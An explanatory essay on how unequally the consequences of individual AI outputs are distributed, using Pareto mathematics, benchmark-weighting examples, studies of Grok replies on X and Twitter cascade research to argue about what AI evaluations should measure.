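# Heavy-Tailed Impact of Individual AI Outputs and What Evaluation Should Target

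## What does it mean for a few outputs to carry most of the impact?

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files or booking a flight. Their outputs in daily use differ enormously in their consequences, and a small number may account for most of the good and most of the harm that a model does. Developers and outside testers evaluate models mostly by averaging their results on a set of tasks. What a useful test should measure depends on how much of a model's impact comes from a few outputs.

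Most responses probably have little impact. On the social network X, users can tag xAI's chatbot Grok, and it replies in public. *Asking Grok* (2026) draws on 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025. The median reply got 44 impressions (displays on a screen) and no likes, replies or reposts. Presumably few people read it besides the person who asked.

Before a football match in November 2025 between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot gave West Midlands Police in England a response that referred to a game between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The force included the invented game in its advice to a local safety advisory group, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The group then decided to ban Maccabi's fans from the match, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has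 ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). By August 2026, the police-conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member over the ban.

### Basic terms

An output is one response or action that a model produces. Its impact is the total of its consequences, good or bad. Impact is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the output. In the police case, for example, the invented game was one of eight inaccuracies in the advice, and Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reported the chief inspector's conclusion that the force had read new information as support for what it already believed. The group might well have banned the fans anyway. In that case, the impact of Copilot's output is only part of the ban's consequences,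 and maybe a small part.

Reach is the number of people who see an output or something copied from it. Impressions on X approximate reach, though one person can account for several impressions.

Two other terms, stakes and severity, are easy to confuse. Stakes are how much depends on an output being right, and an evaluator can estimate them before seeing the model's answer. For example, a question about a child's dose of paracetamol has high stakes whether or not the model gets it right. Severity is how bad a given failure is, on a stated scale. Answering that same question with a dose ten times too high is a much more severe failure than answering with one 5% too high.

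A grader is the person, classifier or model that decides whether an output failed and how badly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also counts ordinary code as a grader, such as a script that runs a program's tests. It distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Impact also depends on whether the traveller caught the flight and how much the trip mattered, and a grader normally has no information about either.

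A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a benchmark average is usually the proportion of items the model gets right. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, points out that this average can be used either to measure how well the model does on these particular items or to estimate how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Either way, a plain average gives every item the same weight, so a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose lower the score equally.

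### Heavy tails

A distribution describes how often each size of something occurs. In an exponential distribution, if one output in a thousand exceeds some level of impact, one in a million exceeds twice that level and one in a billion exceeds three times it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than this, so a few outputs can account for most of the total impact.

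The standard example carries the name of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth. Suppose every output has at least some minimum impact m, and the chance that an output's impact exceeds x is (m/x)^α. The exponent α sets how quickly large values become rare. Doubling x divides the number of outputs above it by 2^α, which is about 2.1 when α is 1.1 and 4 when α is 2. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. (The tail index ξ, which equals 1/α for a Pareto distribution, runs the other way: larger means heavier.)

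The share of the total that belongs to the top fraction p follows in two steps. The top fraction begins at the level that outputs exceed with probability p, which is m·p^(−1/α). The part of the total that lies above any level x is (x/m)^(1−α), which comes from integrating impact times its probability density above x and dividing by the same integral over the whole range. Putting the first expression into the second gives

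share of the top fraction p = p^((α−1)/α), for α greater than 1.

Among a million outputs, the top 0.1% is a thousand outputs. If α = 1.1, the exponent in the formula is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and 0.001^0.091 is about 0.53, so the top thousand carry about 53% of the impact. If α = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and they carry about 3%. That is still about thirty times what they would carry if every output had equal impact, but a tester who ignored them would miss little of the total.

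Real quantities lie near both values. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* fitted power laws to the upper parts of a dozen data sets. Its exponents describe the density, so they are one larger than α. Subtracting one gives an α of about 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, 1.4 for website hits and 2.0 for citations to scientific papers. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) notes that the "80/20 rule", by which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, holds for only one exponent, which is an α of about 1.16 in the notation used here.

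| Distribution | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 86% | 66% | 53% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 38% |
| Pareto, α = 1.4 | 63% | 27% | 14% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45% | 10% | 3% |
| Exponential | 52% | 6% | 0.8% |

The last two rows show that a heavy tail is different from inequality in general. The top fifth of an exponential distribution holds more of the total than the top fifth of a Pareto distribution with α = 2. The Pareto distribution has the larger share only when we compare the most extreme cases.

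When α is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies because the distribution has no finite mean. Any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average can vary wildly between samples. As the sample grows, the top 1% comes to account for nearly all of the total.

There are good reasons to be careful with figures like 53%. Many very skewed quantities do not follow a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the abundance of bird species and the sizes of wildfires as examples. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) adds that a quantity calculated from such a law may agree with the data much less well than the law itself does. The share formula is such a calculation, and its result is sensitive to α. Raising α from 1.1 to 1.16 lowers the share of the top 0.1% from 53% to 38%.

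Real impacts also have a ceiling. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes a fire insurer whose possible claims follow a power law with an infinite average, so it is sure to go broke eventually. Commenters objected that an insurer never owes more than the sum of its policy limits. The objection also applies to AI outputs, which cannot reach more people than are alive. But a ceiling only reduces the concentration of impact and does not eliminate it. If α is 1.1 and no output can have more than a million times the minimum impact, the top 0.1% of outputs account for about 38% of the total, compared with 53% without the ceiling.

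### Rare, severe and consequential

Writers on AI use "tail" for at least four things: rare kinds of input, rare failures, severe failures, and outputs with large consequences. These often occur together, so people confuse them, but an output can involve any one without the others.

The "long tail" usually means rare kinds of input. Language contains many uncommon items, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained on more text keeps encountering new ones that it sees only once. In that paper's simplified model, one such item in the context is enough to derail the rest of the text. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing failures from rare inputs one at a time is hopeless, because if any six of a system's 100 subsystems can interact in a new way, there are about a trillion places for something to go wrong. One commenter replied that having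 many possible failures doesn't make them likely. Rare inputs also often cause no trouble, as when someone asks where an unusual surname comes from and gets a correct answer that nobody else ever reads.

Rare failures can come from ordinary prompts, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model may fail on an everyday question once in ten thousand attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of a harmful output for a given query, down to probabilities of about that size. But rare outputs are not necessarily harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts lead to extreme behaviour, and it can count a response as extreme for its length alone. If a model answers a simple question at five times the necessary length once in ten thousand attempts,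 the failure is rare but mild, and takes up a minute of the reader's time.

The severity of errors can vary independently of their frequency. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that models with matched accuracy could differ about tenfold in their expected load of catastrophic errors. A severe failure can also be common and do little damage. Suppose a model regularly invents court rulings when lawyers ask it for precedents. An invented ruling would rank high on most severity scales, but a lawyer who looks up every ruling would find nothing and delete the reference, losing only a few minutes.

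An output can also have large consequences when nothing goes wrong. Good help with an everyday request can change more than a spectacular mistake that nobody acts on. People routinely ask chatbots to help draft a letter or a legal claim, and Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* reported one such success in Australia, as well as the case of another worker who lost $1,230 because of AI.

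### The premise, and three ways it could be true

The premise is that a small fraction of outputs accounts for most of the total impact of models in actual use. The mathematics of heavy tails does not establish this. The formula gives the degree of concentration once α is known, but nobody can determine α for impact from a model's design.

The claim that a few outputs carry most of the impact could easily be false. Suppose a model saves each of a hundred million people five minutes a day. That is more than eight million hours a day, spread so evenly that no single output accounts for more than a few minutes. For the claim to hold, the outputs with dramatic consequences would have to outweigh all of it. Not everything about chatbots is as heavy-tailed as wealth, either. In the sample behind *Asking Grok*, the most active 1% of users accounted for 8.56% of the activity, close to the top 1%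 share in the α = 2 row of the table and far below the 66% at α = 1.1. (A sample of replies will miss some of what the heaviest users do, so the true figure is probably higher.) This figure measures only use, and reach or consequences could still be far more concentrated.

The tail also includes benefits. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* predicts that both the value and the risk of advanced AI will come mainly from very large numbers of unusual cases, though a commenter saw no reason for the two to go together. Either way, benefits and harms need separate totals, because the share formula works only when all the amounts are positive. If a model's benefits add up to 100 units and its harms to 95, the net total is 5, and a single output worth 10 units would account for 200% of it.

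If the premise is true, evidence for it should turn up along at least one of three routes.

One way an output can have a large impact is by reaching very many people, even if its consequences for each reader are modest. On X, an output's reach depends heavily on where it appears. *@GrokSet* (2026) refers to the "power law" nature of conversations there and cautions against comparing a chatbot's reply in a quiet thread with a person's reply in a viral one.

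Another is a consequential decision or action. The invented football match didn't need to reach many people, because it mattered through the few who prepared and used the police advice. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which similar AI errors embarrassed governments after generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. How much any of those errors changed a decision is a separate question, for the same reason as in the police case.

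The remaining route to large impact is one flaw repeated across many conversations. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok told a user that the video was a "meme edit" and that Kirk was fine, and it made similar claims in several other exchanges, according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Even a rare flaw can affect many conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 with such potential. The paper found actual distortion at lower rates.

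When the same flaw recurs across many outputs, impact should be counted by flaw rather than by output. If each of those 76,000 conversations had a small impact, a ranking of single outputs would show no heavy tail. Grouping the same outputs by the flaw that produced them could show that one flaw accounts for a large share of the harm. A test that detects this flaw once therefore provides evidence about all 76,000 conversations.

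The routes can also combine. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, reported that the UK Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the applicant's case and one to search policy, and that the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Few people read any one summary, but each can affect whether somebody may stay in the country, and a mistake that the summarising tool makes repeatedly would enter many decisions.

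## When does an average score mislead?

A plain average weights all outputs equally. Whether this leads to the wrong choice of model depends mostly on which outputs fail. If failures are spread evenly across high-stakes and low-stakes outputs, equal weighting does not distort the ranking.

### Stakes and failure

Let W be the stakes of an output, and let L be 1 if the output fails and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark average estimates the failure rate, which is the expected value of L, or E[L]. E[WL] is the average loss when each failure is weighted by its stakes.

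The covariance of W and L measures whether the two tend to be high together. By definition it is the expected value of (W − E[W])(L − E[L]). Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms leaves E[WL] − E[W]E[L], so

E[WL] = E[W]E[L] + Cov(W, L).

E[W] depends on what users ask for, so it is the same for all models that receive the same prompts. If stakes and failure are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the weighted loss is the failure rate times E[W], so both measures rank models in the same order. A positive covariance means that a model fails disproportionately often when the stakes are high, so its failure rate makes it look better than it is. The two measures rank a pair of models differently only if the model with more failures has the lower covariance, by more than E[W] times the gap in failure rates.

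### Two imaginary models

Suppose a company's chatbot will produce 1,000,000 outputs. Of these, 999,000 are routine, such as rewording an email, and have stakes of 1. The other 1,000 are critical, such as answering a question about a drug dose, and have stakes of 10,000. Model A fails on 2% of routine outputs and 5% of critical ones. Model B fails on 4% of routine outputs and 1% of critical ones.

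| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine failures | 19,980 | 39,960 |
| Critical failures | 50 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Loss from routine failures | 19,980 | 39,960 |
| Loss from critical failures | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Total weighted loss | 519,980 | 139,960 |

A has half the error rate of B but 3.7 times the loss. E[W] is about 11, so the error rates alone would imply a loss per output of 0.22 for A and 0.44 for B. The covariance term in the identity adds 0.30 to A's loss and subtracts 0.30 from B's, giving 0.52 and 0.14.

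The choice of B doesn't depend on the exact figure of 10,000. B makes 19,980 more routine failures than A but 40 fewer critical ones, so B is better whenever a critical output matters more than about 500 times as much as a routine one. An evaluator who can't decide whether the ratio is 5,000 or 50,000 can still choose B. The example is extreme, though, because the critical outputs are 0.1% of the total and carry 91% of the stakes. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the top 0.1% carry 53%.

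### Why samples usually miss the largest losses

Even with the right weights, a randomly sampled benchmark can miss critical items entirely. Each output drawn has a 99.9% chance of being routine, so a benchmark of 1,000 items has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of containing no critical items.

A benchmark that does contain a critical item usually isn't much better, because A handles 95% of them correctly. The chance that the 1,000 items include at least one critical failure by A is only about 5%. In the other 95% of benchmarks, A's weighted loss comes out at around 0.02 per output, when the true value is 0.52. In the unlucky 5%, one failure adds 10,000 to the total and the estimate jumps to about 10, nearly twenty times too high. A tester with perfect weights would therefore normally conclude that A is better. (Testing critical outputs more often than they occur is the obvious remedy.)

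Sample averages of heavy-tailed quantities behave in the same way. Over very many samples the errors cancel out, but they do so because a few samples are far too high and most are too low. Take the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and draw 1,000 values. Half of all such samples contain nothing above about 745 times the minimum, yet values above that level contribute 52% of the true mean. The samples without them average a little under half of the true mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the share of single observations below the true mean at 92% for power laws of the 80/20 kind. (For an exact Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, the figure is 90%.)

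More data helps very little. With a million draws instead of a thousand, the half of samples that lack the largest values still fall short of the true mean by about 28%. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) describes the law of large numbers, by which sample averages approach the true mean, as "extremely" slow when α is between 1 and 2. Halving the error of an average normally takes four times as much data, but at α = 1.1 it takes about 2,000 times as much.

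The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. If α is still above 1, the average converges, but its errors follow a stable distribution instead of a normal one, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains. The usual confidence intervals then become unreliable. When α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and the sample average tends to keep growing as the sample grows. At α = 0.8, for example, a sample 10,000 times larger typically has an average about ten times higher.

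Real impacts have a ceiling, so their true mean is finite, but if the ceiling is very high, the average of a small sample can still be far from that mean. For example, deaths in a war cannot exceed the world's population, yet *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimated that the true mean was almost three times the sample mean when the data included smaller conflicts. The factor of three is uncertain because it relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the recorded wars.

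A failure rate has none of these difficulties, since each item contributes either 0 or 1. For A, a random benchmark of 1,000 items would give a failure rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The benchmark would reliably show that A fails less often than B, so anyone who used it to choose between them would choose the wrong model.

### Are stakes and failure related in practice?

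In the example the relation between stakes and failure is an assumption. The few attempts to measure it have given mixed results.

On questions about construction regulations, the relation between a question's weight and its errors was close to zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave life-safety questions a weight of 3, compliance questions 2 and general questions 1, then subtracted the plain error rate from the weighted one. This difference, which equals the covariance divided by the average weight, averaged +0.5 percentage points across 97 test runs. Its confidence interval included zero in 87 of the 95 runs with full records. However, with weights between 1 and 3, even the least favourable arrangement of errors could have changed the error rate by only about 17%. By contrast, weighting raises the error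 rate from 2.0% to 4.7% for model A, whose weights run from 1 to 10,000, and lowers it from 4.0% to 1.3% for model B.

Weighting errors by harm sometimes changes the level of a score but not the ranking. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) measured how many questions about medical images an AI system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. Weights of 1, 3 and 9 for low, moderate and high harm hardly changed the ranking of the methods, but on one dataset they roughly halved the number of questions that any of the methods could answer. A hospital could have used the unweighted results to choose a method, but not to decide how many questions to give it.

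The clearest sign of a positive covariance comes from voice agents, which take actions during phone calls. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) kept a caller's words fixed and changed only the sound. In one scenario, the caller agrees to have their utility supply disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none applied the required hold. Across 28 systems, agents went ahead with the routine request in 41% of the calls where the sound warranted protective action, and overreacted in 12% of the matching calls where it didn't. In 68 of the 182 scenarios where the sound changes the right action, acting on the words alone would put life or physical safety at risk. Mangla chose scenarios where the words alone are misleading, so the 41% is probably much higher than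 the rate on ordinary calls.

Caution also matters, because a model can avoid a serious mistake by declining to answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse, for instance because information is missing. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned 1 point, a needless refusal lost 2, and a wrong answer lost an amount that depended on its likely consequences, as judged by language models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall utility score, 0.82 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this gap may have little to do with how serious the errors were, since Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused and Sol only 62%. Still, Lei and colleagues found that Sol's readiness to answer helped it in domains where errors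 had minor consequences and hurt it in domains where they had serious ones.

Their scoring rule also shows how a model like B could arise. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least (c − 2)/(c + 1). That is 25% when c is 3, 73% when c is 10 and 97% when c is 100. A model that followed this rule would give fewer wrong answers as the stakes rose, but it would also refuse more often.

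### Artificial jagged intelligence

An average can mislead even if all outputs have equal stakes, because each organisation uses AI for its own mix of tasks, which may differ from the benchmark's. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), analyses this mismatch. "Jagged" means that an AI system can do one task well and fail at another that looks much the same. In Gans's model, deployment loss (the average loss in an organisation's own use) exceeds benchmark loss exactly when the system does worst on the tasks the organisation uses it for most.

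The covariance identity also applies here, with frequency in place of stakes. For each kind of task, let U be its share of the organisation's work divided by its share of the benchmark. U averages 1 over the benchmark, so deployment loss equals benchmark loss plus Cov(U, L). Suppose a benchmark is half emails and half contract reviews, and a model fails on 2% of the emails and 10% of the reviews, for a benchmark loss of 6%. The model would fail on 8.4% of tasks at a law firm whose work is 80% contract review, and on 3.6% at an office whose work is 80% email.

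An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives a reason to expect the unfavourable case. It represents tasks as points on a line. The AI system is exactly right at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. In a gap of length X, the average squared error is X/6. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight would measure an average error of E[X]/6, but users land in long gaps more often because those gaps contain more tasks. If half the gaps have length 1 and half have length 9, the average gap length is 5, but nine tasks in ten fall in a long gap, so the average task sits in a gap of length 8.2.

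In general, users' average error is 1 + CV² times the benchmark's, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users' average error is twice the benchmark's. A larger or better-trained model corresponds to more densely packed points, which reduces both errors but leaves the factor of two unchanged.

I would not expect exactly this factor in any real organisation.

 

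The factor depends on assumptions about how the gaps are spaced and how the benchmark samples them, and many benchmarks deliberately concentrate on hard tasks. Users who can tell where a model is unreliable can also reverse the effect by no longer relying on it there, and then the benchmark may be too pessimistic about the outputs they use. Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own mix. Providers could also report separate failure rates for routine and critical outputs, which would let readers work out that B is the better model.

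### The case for averages

Plain averages are easy to compute because nobody has to estimate the stakes of each item. They are also stable, as the small standard error for model A illustrates. And they are easier to compare than weighted scores, because two evaluators who use different weights will give the same answers different scores.

Weighting items strictly in proportion to their value may not be best either. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) criticises uniform averaging for implicitly treating every item as equally valuable. In its model, a benchmark designer sets the weights and an AI lab then decides what to improve. For a single item, the best weight is wx/(x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the lab can improve on it, s is the noise in its score and r is the lab's aversion to risk. A valuable item with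 a very noisy score should therefore get less weight than its value alone would suggest.

The main argument for averages is that models tend to get better at everything together. If one model fails less often than another on both routine and critical outputs, it has the lower loss under any positive weights. If A had failed on 0.5% of critical outputs instead of 5%, the model with the better plain average would have been the right choice.

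Benchmark scores largely move together. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 across pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variation in scores to a single factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying dimensions captured most of the variation in an 84-by-133 table of public scores, well enough to predict many of the missing scores.

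Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The agreement may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence.

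The reason the scores move together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on each ability and happen to improve many at once. A better average should carry over to critical tasks that nobody has tested if the deep explanation is right, but it might not if the contingent one is. According to the essay, the contingent explanation is slightly supported by a second pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's Claude models do well at agentic tasks and less well at vision and maths.

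Weather researchers have tested forecasts of extremes separately from average performance. AI models now match or beat the leading physics-based systems on standard scores, but *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that an earlier assessment concluded they were structurally limited in forecasting record-breaking events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that probabilistic AI models, which forecast a range of outcomes and the chance of each, missed fewer heat records than the main European physics-based system and predicted the records' intensity more accurately. In this case, the models with better average scores also did better on extremes, but researchers needed a separate test to establish that.

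The assumption that everything improves together is much less reliable for safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed strongly, even across different capabilities, but rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, correlated at 0.66 to 0.82 with a general-knowledge test, while the success rate on safe cases alone correlated at only 0.04 to 0.32.

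Accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy, and had barely improved on one of its two benchmarks. The difference matters most when two models have similar scores, as they often do when people use a benchmark to choose between them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured the share of questions that each model answers correctly on nearly every attempt. Across all models, this share gave much the same ranking as accuracy, but in 24% of pairs with nearly equal accuracy, the more accurate model had the smaller share.

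## How unequally do AI outputs spread, and can the spread be foreseen?

Reach is one of the few parts of impact that outsiders can count, because social networks show a post's views, likes and reposts. To test the most widely seen outputs more often than the rest, an evaluator would have to recognise them before they spread.

### Chatbot replies on X

The median of 44 impressions in *Asking Grok* describes an ordinary reply, and it would be the same however popular the most popular replies were. It is low partly because of where the replies appear. About 80% of the prompts were replies in an existing thread, so most readers would have to open the thread and scroll down to find Grok's answer. The posts that people asked about were much more visible, with about 1.2 million impressions on average. (A few enormous posts pull up that average, so it isn't directly comparable with a median.)

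The sample also contains about two prompts for every post that people asked Grok about, so a mistake that Grok repeats under a popular post can reach several small audiences.

In *@GrokSet*, a collection of 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok, Grok's replies got 38.8 likes on average, while the median reply in *Asking Grok* got none. The two samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that a small minority of replies gets most of the likes.

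The margin of error on that average also suggests a heavy tail. It is 2.06 likes across about 407,000 Grok replies, which implies a standard deviation of about 670 likes. That is 17 times the average, whereas in an exponential distribution the two are equal. If likes followed a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve) with this average and standard deviation, the top 1% of replies would receive about half of all likes. The true share could be quite different, because a single reply with about 430,000 likes could produce the same standard deviation.

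Human replies in these threads got 54.5 likes on average, 40% more than Grok's. But a randomly drawn human reply has more likes than a randomly drawn Grok reply only 0.6 percentage points more often than it has fewer, so the difference in averages must come mainly from a few very popular human replies. Some of those were probably popular just because their threads were. *@GrokSet* estimates that Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human replies in the same thread. The paper suggests, but didn't test, that this is because people endorse posts that stir emotion or express a group identity, and Grok's neutral tone does neither.

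Both samples lack replies that disappeared before the researchers could collect them, for example because a moderator removed them. The missing replies may include some of the most consequential ones. *@GrokSet* may also contain too many busy or controversial threads, which would raise its averages.

### Cascades and broadcasts

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study of ordinary posts, gives a clearer picture of the tail. It traced about a billion cascades on Twitter (now X) between July 2011 and June 2012. A cascade is an original post and all the reposts that descend from it. The posts linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites. If a person posted a link that an account they followed had already posted, the study normally counted it as a repost, even when the person gave no credit.

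The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, so ten original posts led to about three reposts altogether. One cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. A tenfold increase in size therefore made a cascade about 25 times rarer. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, this corresponds to a Pareto exponent α of about 1.4, the same as for website hits.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the concentration. In a Pareto distribution, values above any level x average xα/(α − 1), so cascades of at least 100 posts would average about 350 posts. Since only one cascade in 4,000 is this large, they contribute 350/4,000, or about 0.09, to the overall average of 1.3 posts per cascade. The largest 0.025% of cascades thus contain about 7% of all posts. Original posts are spread fairly evenly, so the concentration is in reposts. These make up only 0.3 of the 1.3 posts in an average cascade,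 and the largest cascades account for nearly 30% of them.

The number of reposts is only a rough guide to reach. The most popular Twitter accounts had tens of millions of followers at the time, so one of their posts could reach more people without any reposts than a cascade of 100 posts from ordinary accounts.

Goel and colleagues also asked how the large cascades had grown. A post can spread by broadcast, where many people receive it directly from one source, or from person to person, where each person passes it to a few others, who pass it on in turn. The study distinguished the two by measuring structural virality, the average number of steps between all pairs of posts in a cascade. If everyone reposts directly from the source, any two reposts are two steps apart, one up to the source and one back down, so structural virality is close to 2. It is higher when a post has passed through many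 generations of sharing.

Large cascades were mostly broadcasts. Among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, about the same as in a branching tree three or four generations deep. Cascades of similar size varied a lot in shape, and size correlated only weakly with structural virality (0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for images and videos). Goel and colleagues concluded that if anything consistently explained popularity, it was the size of the largest broadcast.

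Their simulations help explain the heavy tail. They modelled the sharing of a post as the spread of a disease, with each infected person passing it to each contact with a fixed probability. When people had similar numbers of contacts and all posts were equally infectious, cascade sizes clustered around the average, unlike in the real data. Letting infectiousness vary between posts produced a heavy tail, but it also made the largest cascades the most structurally viral. The best match came from a network in which the number of contacts ranged from tens to tens of millions, which reproduced many features of the data even though every post was equally infectious. A few posts can therefore spread enormously without being better or more provocative than the rest.

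This matters for AI outputs because an output's reach may depend less on the output than on who posts it. Most chatbot outputs are never posted. If users posted one output in a thousand, and these spread like the Twitter links, one output in four million would start a cascade of 100 posts or more. A chatbot that produced a billion outputs a day would still start 250 such cascades.

### AI-generated misinformation

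Researchers have also compared AI-generated images and videos with other misleading posts. They found the posts through Community Notes, where X users write notes about posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 66,000 pairs of notes and posts with images and 86,000 with videos, where each note's writer had labelled the post as misleading. It counts a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies together exceeded the 99th percentile for that month, with separate thresholds for images and videos. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts, and the ratio for AI-generated videos was 1.25. Since about 1% of posts are viral by this definition,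 an AI-generated image had a roughly 1.6% chance of going viral. Real photographs with misleading captions were slightly less common among viral posts, with a ratio of 0.91.

There were only about 2,000 image posts a month, so each month's top 1% was about 20 posts and the monthly ratios fluctuated a lot. Defining viral posts as the top 1% also fixes their number in advance. This definition can show which kinds of post are in the top 1%, but not what share of attention the top 1% received.

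Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, also had data on impressions for 82,076 misleading posts, each with a note that raters had found helpful. The 6,024 posts that contained AI-generated content got 40% more impressions on average than the others. After adjusting for differences such as topic, format and posting account, Drolsbach and colleagues estimated that AI-generated posts got 12% more impressions and 16% more reposts.

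In both studies, AI-generated posts did somewhat better than other misleading posts with notes. It is much harder to draw conclusions about AI-generated posts in general, because someone has to see a post before they can write a note about it. Posts in the second study averaged about 2 million impressions. An AI-generated picture that only twelve people saw would almost certainly be missing from both data sets, so neither shows how likely an AI-generated picture is to spread. They also don't show whether AI-generated posts spread further than human ones overall, because they exclude posts that nobody considered misleading.

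Even the comparison between misleading posts could be biased. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, the first note on an AI-generated image typically came 11.7 hours after the post, compared with 9.4 hours for a misleading caption, perhaps because AI fakes need a larger audience before anyone spots them. If so, the ones with notes would be unusually popular even if AI fakes as a whole were not. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because both studies relied heavily on the text of the notes to identify AI-generated content. A fake that everyone took for a real photograph might be counted as a misleading caption or be missing altogether.

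Counting posts also differs from counting outputs. Someone who wants a convincing fake might generate 50 images and post only the best one. That would be one post in the studies, but an evaluator of the image generator would count 50 outputs, 49 of which had no reach.

### Predicting what will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get, using information available before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained a statistical model on the first three weeks of tweets and tested it on the last week. They measured its success by R², the share of the variance in retweet counts that the predictions explain. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

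Information about the content barely helped prediction. R² stayed below 0.05 even when the model included the topic of the linked page and the number of retweets the same link had received in the past. Basic facts about the person posting, such as their number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets of the person's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the information together.

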